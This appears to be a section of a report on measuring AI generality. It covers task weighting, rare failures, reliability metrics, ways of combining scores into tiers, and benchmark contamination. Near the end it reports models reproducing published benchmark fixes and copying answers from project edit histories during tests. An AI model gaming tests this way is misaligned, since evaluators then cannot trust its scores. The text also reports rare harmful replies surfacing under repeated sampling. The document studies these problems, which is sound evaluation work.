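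Frequency weights give a caller's chance of getting a correct answer. Weights based on hours or pay are better for estimating how much of the work the system can do. Equal shares are less neutral than they look, because they depend on how the designer divides up the tasks. Splitting the routine calls into four groups would raise the score from 69% to 86%. Stakes weights are the most useful for a health service that wants to know how much harm to expect, but someone has to choose the figure of 200.

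### Rare tasks, rare circumstances and rare failures

People use "edge cases" or "the tail" for three different problems. A rare task is a kind of work that seldom comes up, such as treating a snakebite in Norway. A rare circumstance complicates a common task, as when a patient who has just become pregnant asks for a repeat prescription. A rare failure can happen on an ordinary task in ordinary circumstances. A language model's output involves chance, so the same question might get 9,999 good answers and one dangerous one.

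A designer can find rare tasks by searching old records and create rare circumstances by changing the details of common tasks. Finding rare failures requires running the same task many times. A battery of 1,000 different tasks, each run once, could include plenty of unusual work and still miss nearly all failures that happen once in 10,000 attempts.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests that the models should refuse. With the randomness in its output switched off, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 1.6% and 64%, so two models that look equally safe in a single run can differ when each request is repeated thousands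 of times.

### How many trials it takes

If 1 in 100 calls to the advice line is unusual, a random sample of 100 calls has a 37% chance of containing no unusual ones. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 trials with no failures ($0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$), or about 4,700 if one trial fails. If the claim is about unusual calls only, a tester who draws calls at random needs about 300,000 to get 3,000 unusual ones.

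The classic example of this problem is the self-driving car. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to prove they are safe. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If $R$ is the chance of driving a mile without a death and $C$ is the desired confidence, the number of failure-free miles required is

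$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)}$$

For 95% confidence, this gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years, and that assumes nobody dies. Other goals take much longer, while more common events are much easier to measure:

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
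| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A car could be excellent at avoiding scrapes in car parks and still do badly in the unusual situations that kill people. Counting crashes instead of deaths could therefore be misleading, even though crashes are about 170 times as common and so provide more data.

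The human baseline also depends on which vehicles and years it covers. Kalra and Paddock's death rate includes motorcycles, which are about 20 times as deadly per mile as traffic overall. Excluding them would lower the human rate and increase the distance a test requires. The rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and was 1.20 in 2024.

Real fleets are now approaching these distances. NetChoice's *The Safest Driver on the Road Isn't Human*, an article from a technology trade group, puts Waymo's total at 220.6 million miles with no human driver. That is 80% of 275 million, but Waymo accumulated those miles while already carrying passengers. Applying the formula to all of them also assumes that the system never changed. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a safety engineers' mailing list, describes the same difficulty with airliners. Regulators can see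 in retrospect that most types had few accidents, but predicting whether a new type will is much harder.

Testers also need to know how many tasks a system attempted. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, by the American road-safety institute IIHS, driverless-car companies in the US have to report crashes but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rate. If a company reports only its AI system's serious mistakes and not the number of tasks attempted, testers can't calculate how often the system makes them.

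### Getting more information from fewer trials

The simplest remedy is to oversample the rare group and then weight it properly, as with the disputed insurance claims. If a tester draws 1,000 calls to the advice line at random, only about ten will be unusual, and the stakes score will have a standard error of about 10 points. Drawing 500 unusual and 500 ordinary calls reduces that error to 1.5 points and raises the standard error of the frequency score only from 0.5 to 0.6 points, so there is little reason not to oversample when the records allow it.

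Angell and colleagues apply a similar idea, *importance sampling*, to rare failures. They alter the target model's internal activity to make harmful outputs more common, sample from the altered version, and correct for the change. If $p(x)$ is the original model's probability of producing output $x$, $q(x)$ is the altered model's, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate from $k$ samples is

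$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_j)}{q(x_j)}\, h(x_j)$$

Suppose the altered model produces 50 harmful outputs in 500 samples, and each was 1,000 times less likely under the original model. Each then counts as 0.001 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would contain no failures 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. However, the method requires access to a model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have. Harmless rewordings of a request also changed the failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so even a precise estimate for one wording can be far from the rate in real use.

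Testers can also extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates each test query's chance of producing a bad output, fits a line to the ten highest results on a suitable scale, and extends it to queries too rare to appear in the test. Its forecasts were often accurate, but the method assumes that rarer queries follow the same pattern, so it could miss a different kind of failure that appears in only one query in a million.

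Simulators and stress tests create difficult situations on demand. Kalra and Paddock recommend using them alongside road tests, though they expect some uncertainty to remain. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues changed details in medical cases without changing what the doctor should do, and every model's performance declined. The results don't show how common such failures are in ordinary use, which is also true of results on tasks added to a battery because a system fails them.

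### Succeeding every time

An average success rate hides the difference between consistent and occasional failure, as it did for Systems A and B in the 20-task job. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced a measure that reveals it. *Pass^k* is the chance that a system succeeds in all $k$ attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. The similarly named *pass@k* is the chance of at least one success, which is more suitable when software can pick out the correct attempt. If a system succeeds $c$ times in $n$ attempts at a task, the estimate of pass^k for that task is

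$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 8 successes in 10 attempts, pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%, while pass@3 is 100%, because any three of the attempts include a success.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested agents on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary computer software. An agent using GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times. They also ran three models three times on each task:

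| Model | Average success | All three attempts | All three, with clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 38.2% |

If GPT-5 had the same chance of success on every task, it would have passed all three attempts on 19% of them ($0.576^3$). The actual figure of 45% shows that its failures were concentrated in certain tasks, as they were in METR's tests. The last column suggests that ambiguous instructions caused some of the unreliability. That is partly a fault in the test, but real instructions are often ambiguous too.

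A broader study found little progress on reliability over two years. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, giving each model five attempts at each task. The reliability score rose moderately on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks, although accuracy rose steadily on both.

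This result is easy to misread because the score deliberately leaves out how often a model succeeds. One component rates consistency on a task as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the success rate, so a model that fails all five attempts gets a perfect 1 and one that passes four out of five gets 0.36. A model can therefore become much more useful while its consistency score falls. Rabanser and colleagues are right that two equally accurate models can differ in reliability, but pass^k is more informative for a claim about generality because it gives no credit for consistent failure.

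Testers sometimes report a worst-of-several score on health benchmarks by sampling several answers to each question and keeping the lowest score. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey, reports that worst-case performance falls by a third on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations developed with 262 physicians. The size of the drop depends on how many answers the tester samples. If a model scores 90 on nine answers out of ten and 20 on the other, its average is 83, but its expected worst score is 61 in five answers and 33 in 16. Worst-of-several scores are therefore comparable only when testers sample the same number of answers.

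### Should a machine have to handle what people refer to specialists?

Strictly requiring a system to handle rare tasks could demand more generality than humans have. A family doctor who has never seen a particular disease sends the patient to someone who has, and nobody concludes that the doctor lacks general intelligence. Wu and colleagues used real requests from generalist physicians to specialists, so testing generalists on these cases without a specialist measures them on work that generalists had chosen not to do alone. Among the 101 generalists tested, those with AI assistance did better than those without it but still scored below the leading AI models working alone. On these cases, at least, the models already exceed what we expect of a competent generalist.

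On the other hand, much of a professional's value comes from handling unusual cases. An airline could probably find cheaper people to monitor an uneventful flight, but it pays pilots partly for what they can do when an engine fails. A disease that a family doctor sees once in a career may also be a specialist's ordinary work. If a claim covers most human jobs, the specialist's cases belong in the task universe whether or not the designer adds a requirement for rare tasks.

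A reasonable compromise is to let the system refer cases, as a person would. Suppose the system on the advice line recognises 80% of unusual calls and passes them to a specialist, who handles 95% of them correctly. Success on unusual calls rises from 40% to 84%, and the stakes score rises from 59% to 89%, though the system itself is no better at treating anyone than before. The tester should also count unnecessary referrals. If the system refers 5% of routine calls, the specialist gets about 50 needless calls for every 8 useful ones.

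This only works if the system can identify which cases it is likely to get wrong, a skill that Morris and colleagues consider a key prerequisite for generality. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models estimate their overall success rate much better than older ones did. On τ-bench, recent models were also better at identifying which tasks they had failed, but on GAIA they were not. So a model might correctly estimate that it will fail one case in ten and still be unable to identify which one to refer.

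A test of whether a system matches a generalist should therefore let the system refer tasks to specialists, and should compare it with people who can do the same. A test of whether it can replace the whole workforce should not allow referral, because no human specialists would be left.

### Who decides what a failure costs

The stakes score in the advice-line example depends heavily on the assumption that a failure on an unusual call is 200 times as harmful as one on a routine call. If it were only 50 times as harmful, the score would be 79%, and at 1,000 times it would be 45%. Patients, hospitals and insurers could easily disagree about the right number, and a company testing its own product has an incentive to choose a low one.

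Wu and colleagues had 29 physicians rate the possible actions in 100 base cases, with three ratings for each action. The physicians largely agreed about which actions were appropriate. The ratings covered both harmful actions and harmful omissions, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of severe errors. The worst AI system's advice could have led to severe harm in 24.6% of cases and the best system's in 2.9%, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Counting only harmful actions would have missed most severe errors and made doing nothing appear harmless.

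*IatroBench* (2026) shows how the weight given to omissions can change a ranking. Claude Opus averaged 0.79 for harm by omission and 0.16 for harmful advice, while GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 and 0.09. GPT-5.2 is safer if only harmful advice counts, but Opus is safer if a point of omission harm counts for more than about a fifth of a point of harmful advice. Opus itself assigned these scores, so the comparison needs an independent grader before anyone relies on it.

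A severity scale can also hide a debatable judgement. Rabanser and colleagues give low-, medium- and high-severity violations weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Under these weights, a system that causes a severe violation, such as destroying a customer's data, in 1% of tasks gets the same safety score as one that makes a minor error in 4% of them. Few customers would consider those equally bad. The researchers recognise that averages can hide rare disasters, so they keep safety out of their overall reliability score and also report violations by severity.

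Physicians' ratings are expensive, and *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes a panel of language models instead. This would make it practical to rate far more answers, but the models would still apply principles that someone had chosen. Experts are well placed to judge how likely a missed diagnosis is to cause a stroke, but patients and the public should also help decide how many unnecessary hospital visits are worth accepting to prevent one.

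The harm a failure causes also depends on where people use the system. A wrong dose is usually a nuisance if a pharmacist checks the draft, but could be fatal if it goes straight to a patient. Because a claim of generality covers many settings, no single set of stakes weights will suit them all. The designer should set the main weights before testing, show how the score changes under other plausible weights, and publish the success rate for each group so that a hospital or regulator can apply its own weights.

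## Turning many scores into one tier

After setting the weights, a designer still needs a rule for combining the scores. The usual rule is a weighted average, which lets a system make up for failing at one kind of task by doing well at another. Other rules limit or forbid this, so the choice of rule can determine whether the same scores earn a tier.

### Two models under six rules

The ten domain scores in *A Definition of AGI* show how much the result depends on the rule used to combine them. GPT-5 scored zero in only one domain, storing new long-term memories. The table combines the scores in six ways.

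| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten domains | 27% | 57% |
| Average of knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning | 45% | 90% |
| Average of the other six domains | 15% | 35% |
| Share of domains with at least half the points | 20% | 50% |
| Geometric mean of all ten | 0% | 0% |
| Lowest domain | 0% | 0% |

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so one zero makes the whole result zero.

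If a tier required more than 50%, GPT-5 would earn it only under the first two rules. The fourth rule is closest to the one in "Levels of AGI", which requires a given level of performance on most tasks. GPT-5 would narrowly fail the fourth rule because it scores above 50% in only five of the ten domains, one short of a majority.

Suppose the designer gives a share $w$ of the total weight to the four domains in the second row, and splits the weight equally within each group. GPT-5's score is then $35 + 55w$ percent. If every domain has the same weight, $w$ is 0.4 and the score is 57%. The score falls below 50% if $w$ is less than about 0.27, and reaches 80% if $w$ is about 0.82.

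No choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 did at least as well in every domain. We can therefore be much more confident that GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4 on this battery than that it falls above or below any particular threshold.

### The coherence measure

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging because it assumes that strengths can offset weaknesses. The paper replaces the ordinary average with the *generalised mean*, which has an adjustable exponent $p$. For $n$ domain scores $s_i$, it is

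$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The lower the exponent $p$, the less a high score in one domain can offset a low score in another. At $p = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary average, as $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. A system that scores 50% in both of two domains gets 50% under all four rules, while one that scores 90% and 10% gets 50%, 30%, 18% and 10% respectively.

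Fourati avoids choosing one exponent by plotting the result for every $p$ from −1 to 1 and taking the area under the curve, scaled so that a perfect system gets 100%. GPT-5 scores 24% by this measure and GPT-4 scores 7%. GPT-5's ordinary average was 58% on the same data, from the earlier version of *A Definition of AGI*.

GPT-5's area under the curve of 24% depends heavily on its single zero, for memory storage. The formula is undefined at zero for negative exponents, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. This is also why the paper reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 when the true value is 0%. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for memory storage, its ordinary average would have risen by only a tenth of a point, but its area under the curve would have risen to 36%. Few testers could reliably tell a score of 0% from one of 1%, so a measure that changes by 12 points between them is hard to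 use for assigning a tier.

Fourati argues that the stricter scores are more realistic because they are close to results on difficult reasoning benchmarks. GPT-5 Pro got about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and GPT-4 got about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak evidence, because the designers could have made either benchmark easier or harder. The scores also don't match for Gemini 3 Pro in the same paper, where its area under the curve across 17 benchmarks is 67% but its ARC-AGI-2 score is 31%.

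### Should strengths offset weaknesses?

The case against letting high scores offset low ones is that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs durable long-term memory. Fourati points out that the weakest part often limits a complex engineered system, much as one failed task can ruin a product in the O-ring argument. A system that forgets its clients overnight can't run a long project, however good it is at mathematics.

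Fourati also relies on evidence that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, and that extreme imbalance usually comes with impairment. But this means designers of human intelligence tests rarely had to worry about high scores offsetting low ones, since most people's scores are close enough together for an average and a geometric mean to give similar results. We can't infer from this which rule to use for machines, whose scores are much further apart.

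People make up for weakness in one domain with strength in another, which is a good argument for allowing some offsetting between domain scores. A minimum rule or geometric mean over all ten domains would rate a blind person near 0% overall, which is clearly too strict.

The result of a strict rule also depends on how the designer divides the battery into domains. *A Definition of AGI* treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as two domains, in which GPT-5 scored 0 and 4 out of 10. If the designer merges them into one domain worth 20 points, GPT-5's ordinary average stays at 57%, but its weighted geometric mean rises from 0% to 49%. Splitting domains has the opposite effect. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 for reasoning but failed the one-point card-sorting task, so the geometric mean of its scores on the separate reasoning abilities is zero.

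A better compromise is to set a minimum for each ability the claim depends on, and let strengths offset weaknesses above those minimums. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a theoretical scheme of this kind, which groups batteries into families such as reasoning or tool use. A system reaches a level only if its worst battery score in each family clears that family's threshold, and still clears it after modest changes to the batteries. With a threshold of 30% in each of the ten domains, GPT-5 would fail only on memory storage, which is more useful to know than an overall score of zero.

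Measurement error matters more when a system must pass in every domain. Suppose a system's true score is one standard error above the threshold in each of ten domains. It has an 84% chance of passing any one of them, but if the errors are independent, it passes all ten only 18% of the time ($0.84^{10}$). To pass all ten 95% of the time, its true score would have to be about 2.6 standard errors above each threshold. The designer therefore needs many tasks per domain, or a retest for narrow failures.

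### Measuring unevenness on its own

A tester can also report unevenness separately from the overall level. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a *jaggedness index* for this. They first convert each result to a *z-score*, which is the number of standard deviations the model is above or below the human average:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

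Here $x_i$ is the model's score on task $i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of people's scores. Z-scores are capped at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one superhuman result can't dominate. The index is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores. It is zero if the z-scores are all the same, whether they are above or below the human average, so a low index doesn't indicate ability.

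Their worked example uses two tasks, the AIME 2025 mathematics contest and the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored in roughly the top 3% of people in mathematics and the bottom 16% on the puzzles. The next model improved on both, but much more on the puzzles, so its index was lower.

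Morris and colleagues present this only as an illustration of the method. With two tasks, the index is half the gap between their z-scores, and a different pair could give almost any value. If the tasks were a random sample of abilities that follow a bell curve, a 95% confidence interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro's spread would start at about 0.9 and extend far beyond the index's maximum of 3.

The two tasks also compare the models with different groups of people. The mathematics baseline comes from people who take a demanding contest, whom the paper treats as experts. If the baseline came from ordinary adults, most of whom could solve few of these problems, both models would probably reach the cap of 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro's index would then be 2.0 instead of 1.5, even though the model had not changed.

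Even the improvement from 1.50 to 0.91 is partly due to AIME's 15-point maximum, which caps z-scores at 2.50. Gemini 2.5 Pro already averaged 13.2 points on AIME, and there was far more room to improve on the puzzles. A model with perfect scores on both tests would still have an index of 0.47, because the maximum z-score is lower for the puzzles.

The index also needs a human comparison. Morris and colleagues note that individual people are uneven too, which is why their baseline combines many people. If every pair of tasks correlated at 0.5 among people, a typical person's index over a large battery would be about 0.7. It would then be reasonable to call a model jagged if its index were well above 0.7, but not if it were merely above zero.

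### Why models tend to keep their order

A single score is easier to defend if models that do well on some tasks also do well on most others. Ilić and Gignac, like Ren and colleagues, found that many capabilities are linked to training compute. That link would produce such a pattern, and one common factor would explain much of the difference between models.

Data from tests of AI agents show how a common factor can be weak on single tasks and strong in a total. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, reports the average correlation between pairs of tasks on eight benchmarks. It ranges from 0.03 on a web-browsing test to 0.30 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks in a computer's command line. If a single factor caused all of that correlation, it would explain 30% of the variation on a typical Terminal-Bench task. For the total over $m$ tasks with average correlation $r$,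 the share is

$$\frac{mr}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

which comes to 97% for Terminal-Bench. The peculiarities of single tasks mostly cancel out in the total, while the shared part adds up.

The same calculation gives 81% for the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, where the average correlation is only 0.08. The true shares may be lower, because several separate factors could produce the same average correlation. The agents also range from weak to strong. Similarly advanced agents would differ less on the common factor, so their order would depend more on which tasks the designer picked.

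A strong common factor keeps models in the same order when the tasks change, but it doesn't keep their scores the same. Suppose four models can do 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of the tasks in the task universe. If a designer happens to choose harder tasks and each model scores 20 points lower, the ranking stays the same, but only one model reaches a 50% threshold that three should have met.

### What shortened benchmarks reveal about thresholds

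Researchers have recently tested this difference between ranking and measuring by trying to make agent benchmarks cheaper to run. Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed, since a task that every agent passes or every agent fails can't help rank them. This cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%.

With the best selection method for each benchmark, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 under five kinds of checks, including agents with unfamiliar harnesses. Predictions of the scores themselves were much less dependable, explaining 90% of the variation under the easiest check but only 54% under the hardest. Ndzomga therefore warns against using the shortened tests to make claims about absolute capability.

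*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) measured how large the errors in the scores can be. It applied different methods of choosing 20% of the tasks to published results from ten benchmarks. One method adapts the idea of picking tasks that about half of the other agents pass.

| Way of choosing 20% of the tasks | Typical error, SWE-bench Verified | Typical error, CORE-Bench Hard |
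|---|---|---|
| Tasks that about half of other agents pass | 12.6 points | 31.1 points |
| At random | 3.3 points | 9.3 points |
| Spread across types of task | 1.8 points | 4.4 points |

SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix software bugs, and CORE-Bench Hard asks them to reproduce published research. Agents usually pass most SWE-bench Verified tasks and fail most CORE-Bench Hard tasks, so choosing tasks of medium difficulty makes SWE-bench Verified look harder than it is and CORE-Bench Hard look easier. The typical agent succeeds at about 23% of all CORE-Bench Hard tasks, but it passed five of the nine selected ones, or 56%. It would therefore clear a 50% threshold on the selected tasks that it misses on the full benchmark.

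This comparison is slightly unfair to the original method, because Asgari and colleagues adapted it to a fixed budget and left out the statistical correction that Ndzomga recommends for estimating full scores. But it still clearly shows that tasks chosen to separate models can be a poor basis for a tier. Spreading the selection across types of task can also be unreliable. On a competitive programming benchmark, it had a typical error of 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random selection.

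Dropping the tasks that nearly every agent fails also removes evidence about what AI systems still can't do. Those tasks add little to a ranking, but they are some of the most important for judging whether a system is general.

A designer could try to avoid absolute scores by defining tiers relative to people, as "Levels of AGI" does. A system would then reach the 50th percentile by scoring higher than half the people who took the same battery. But rankings stay stable across different mixes of tasks only when the test-takers have similar patterns of strengths. Gemini 2.5 Pro could rank far above the average person or well below, depending on whether the battery had more contest mathematics or more visual puzzles.

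### When a new task changes the winner

Ranking models across many tasks is much like holding an election in which models get votes for doing best on each task. Fourati's paper includes Google's published results for several models on 17 benchmarks. Combining these results in three ways puts three of the models in three different orders.

| Rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | GPT-5.1 (58.2%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (56.5%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (55.2%) |
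| Geometric mean | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (42.3%) | GPT-5.1 (39.7%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (36.2%) |
| Majority of benchmarks, two models at a time | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ten benchmarks and loses on six, but it wins several by less than 1.5 points, and most of its losses are larger. GPT-5.1 falls behind Claude on the geometric mean because of ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of understanding computer screens, where it scored 3.5% and Claude scored 36.2%. Without that benchmark, GPT-5.1 leads on the geometric mean too.

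Adding one task can also reverse a ranking based on the ordinary average. If Google had included a second screen-understanding test with the same results, Claude would have led GPT-5.1 by 55.4% to 55.2%. Two near-identical tests give one ability double the weight, even though the designer never chose that weighting. Counting wins would have kept GPT-5.1 ahead, by 13 benchmarks to 5.

Counting wins has its own problem, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 18th century. Suppose three models rank A, B, C on one task, B, C, A on another, and C, A, B on a third. Then A beats B on two tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so there is no overall winner, and adding one more task could decide the result.

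Ranking models by average position avoids such circles, but adding a model can reverse the order of two others. Suppose A comes first and B second on three tasks, and B comes first and A second on two more. A has the better average position. Then a third model, C, is added, and it comes last on the first three tasks and between B and A on the other two. A's positions now add up to 9 and B's to 8, so B is ahead, even though neither model's scores have changed.

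Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more candidates, no voting rule based only on rankings can always produce a consistent order, respect unanimous votes, rank any two candidates without regard to the others, and avoid copying one voter. Averaging benchmark scores avoids this limit because it also uses the size of the gaps between them. The designer must then either treat a point on each benchmark as worth the same or choose different weights.

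Averages have one useful property that many majority-based rules lack. If a model has the higher average on each of two batteries, it also has the higher average on the combined battery. No sensible rule ranks a model below one that it beats on every task. If a company's model leads overall but not on every task, the company should show that the model would still lead if any one benchmark were removed.

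### Reporting a profile or a tier

A tier is useful when people need a yes-or-no answer. A contract whose terms change once a company attains AGI, like the one between OpenAI and Microsoft, can't depend on ten percentages without a rule for combining them. A tier is also harder to advertise selectively than a long list of scores, from which a company can quote only the best.

A tier hides information that users need. GPT-5 is a good choice for transcribing interviews and a poor one for remembering a user's preferences, but users can't tell either from its overall score of 57%. If the threshold for a tier is 50%, a system that scores 51% gets the same tier as one that scores 95%.

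A percentage also encourages people to think that a system scoring 57% is 57% of the way to AGI. Fourati rejects this reading for any system that lacks an essential ability, and calls such a system unevenly developed. Gaining the remaining 43 points could take one breakthrough in memory or several unrelated advances, so the score is a poor guide to how much work is left.

A profile can have too many scores for anyone to take in. Morris and colleagues note that maps of mental abilities have about ten to twenty main categories, whereas ESCO, a European list of occupational skills, has around 14,000 entries. They also suggest comparing a model's measured profile with the strengths and weaknesses its users notice. A tier alone gives too little detail for this comparison. If users keep running into a weakness the tests missed, the tests may not represent real work, or users may not know how to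 get the best out of the model.

It makes sense to publish both the tier and the domain scores, and to fix the tier's rule before testing. For GPT-5, a report could give the 57% average and all ten domain scores, and state that the model fails a 30% minimum only on memory storage. It should also give the result under at least one stricter rule and one other set of weights. Readers could then see that GPT-5 does better than GPT-4 on this battery under any weights, but that it passes a 50% threshold only if a high mathematics score can offset a low memory score.

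## Keeping developers from training for the battery

Announcing a battery and its threshold in advance stops the tester from moving the threshold later, but it also shows developers what to train for. Scores can then rise without the system getting better at the rest of the task universe. Test tasks may get into the training data, or developers may train on close imitations of them. A company may publish only its best attempt. Researchers may also concentrate on the listed skills and neglect everything else.

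### Test tasks in the training data

*Contamination* is the presence of test tasks, or close copies, in a system's training data. In SWE-bench Verified, a model gets a bug report and the code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. The benchmark is especially exposed to contamination because its 500 bugs come from 12 public projects whose developers have already published the fixes.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The hidden tests often required something that wasn't in the bug report, such as a function with a particular name.

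Tests that require details missing from the problem description can help expose contamination, because a model that passes them may have seen the solution in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included the version of the software that had introduced it.

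OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for 15 turns. All three reproduced details of published fixes, and in one case Gemini did so when given little more than the problem's ID. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. This is convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores.

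If the 82 faulty problems were impossible without inside knowledge, a system without that knowledge could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room for real improvement.

Testers can estimate how much training for a test has raised a model's score by writing new questions of the same kind. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 school math word problems to match the GSM8K benchmark in difficulty and style. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models showed little sign of a drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K questions also tended to have larger drops.

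Suppose a system scores 80% on an old battery and 60% on a new one. If the two are equally hard and the system passes every task it has seen before, it had seen half of the old battery ($0.5 \times 100\% + 0.5 \times 60\% = 80\%$). But the new tasks may be harder. To check, evaluators can give both batteries to a model trained before the old battery came out. If that model drops from 50% to 45%, about 5 of the first system's 20 lost points probably reflect harder tasks.

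### A replacement that lasted ten months

In September 2025, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* introduced a harder coding benchmark meant to resist contamination. OpenAI recommended it the following February and withdrew the recommendation in July. By then, the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of these tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27% of the benchmark), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34%). Some of the broken tasks had tests so lenient that incomplete work could pass. Even without those, reviewers considered about a quarter of the benchmark too strict, vague or misleading. To score 80.3%, a system would therefore have to pass some of these tasks,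 by guessing well or finding the answer.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its coding index in June because models had copied fixes from the projects' edit histories. Keeping the tasks out of training data wouldn't have prevented this, because the models could look up the answers during the test.

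### Training on close imitations

A developer can delete every exact copy of a test question and still train on thousands of near-copies. In 2023, Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a fairly small model on reworded test questions, and it matched GPT-4 on the original benchmarks. Filters that looked for matching text missed the reworded questions.

Imitations can also come from the people who supply the test questions. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, trained versions of one model on the same amount of data but varied how much of it came from the Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought limited benefits on other tasks. Because the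 amount of training data stayed the same, this is good evidence that the gain came from practising one kind of question.

### Publishing only the best attempt

Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

To measure the advantage of hiding low scores, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising, but a company that could hide the lower score would have gained four places by luck. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

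They then entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Some of that gap may be a real difference in quality, and choosing the better version is a normal part of development. But the score that decided the choice probably includes some good luck, so publishing it is a mistake. The company should test the chosen version again with new votes.

A developer can raise a system's chance of passing an ordinary battery by trying several sets of tasks and reporting only the best result. Suppose a system can do half of all eligible tasks, and a tier requires 55 out of 100. The system has an 18% chance of passing on one random set. With ten independent sets, the chance of passing at least one rises to 87%.

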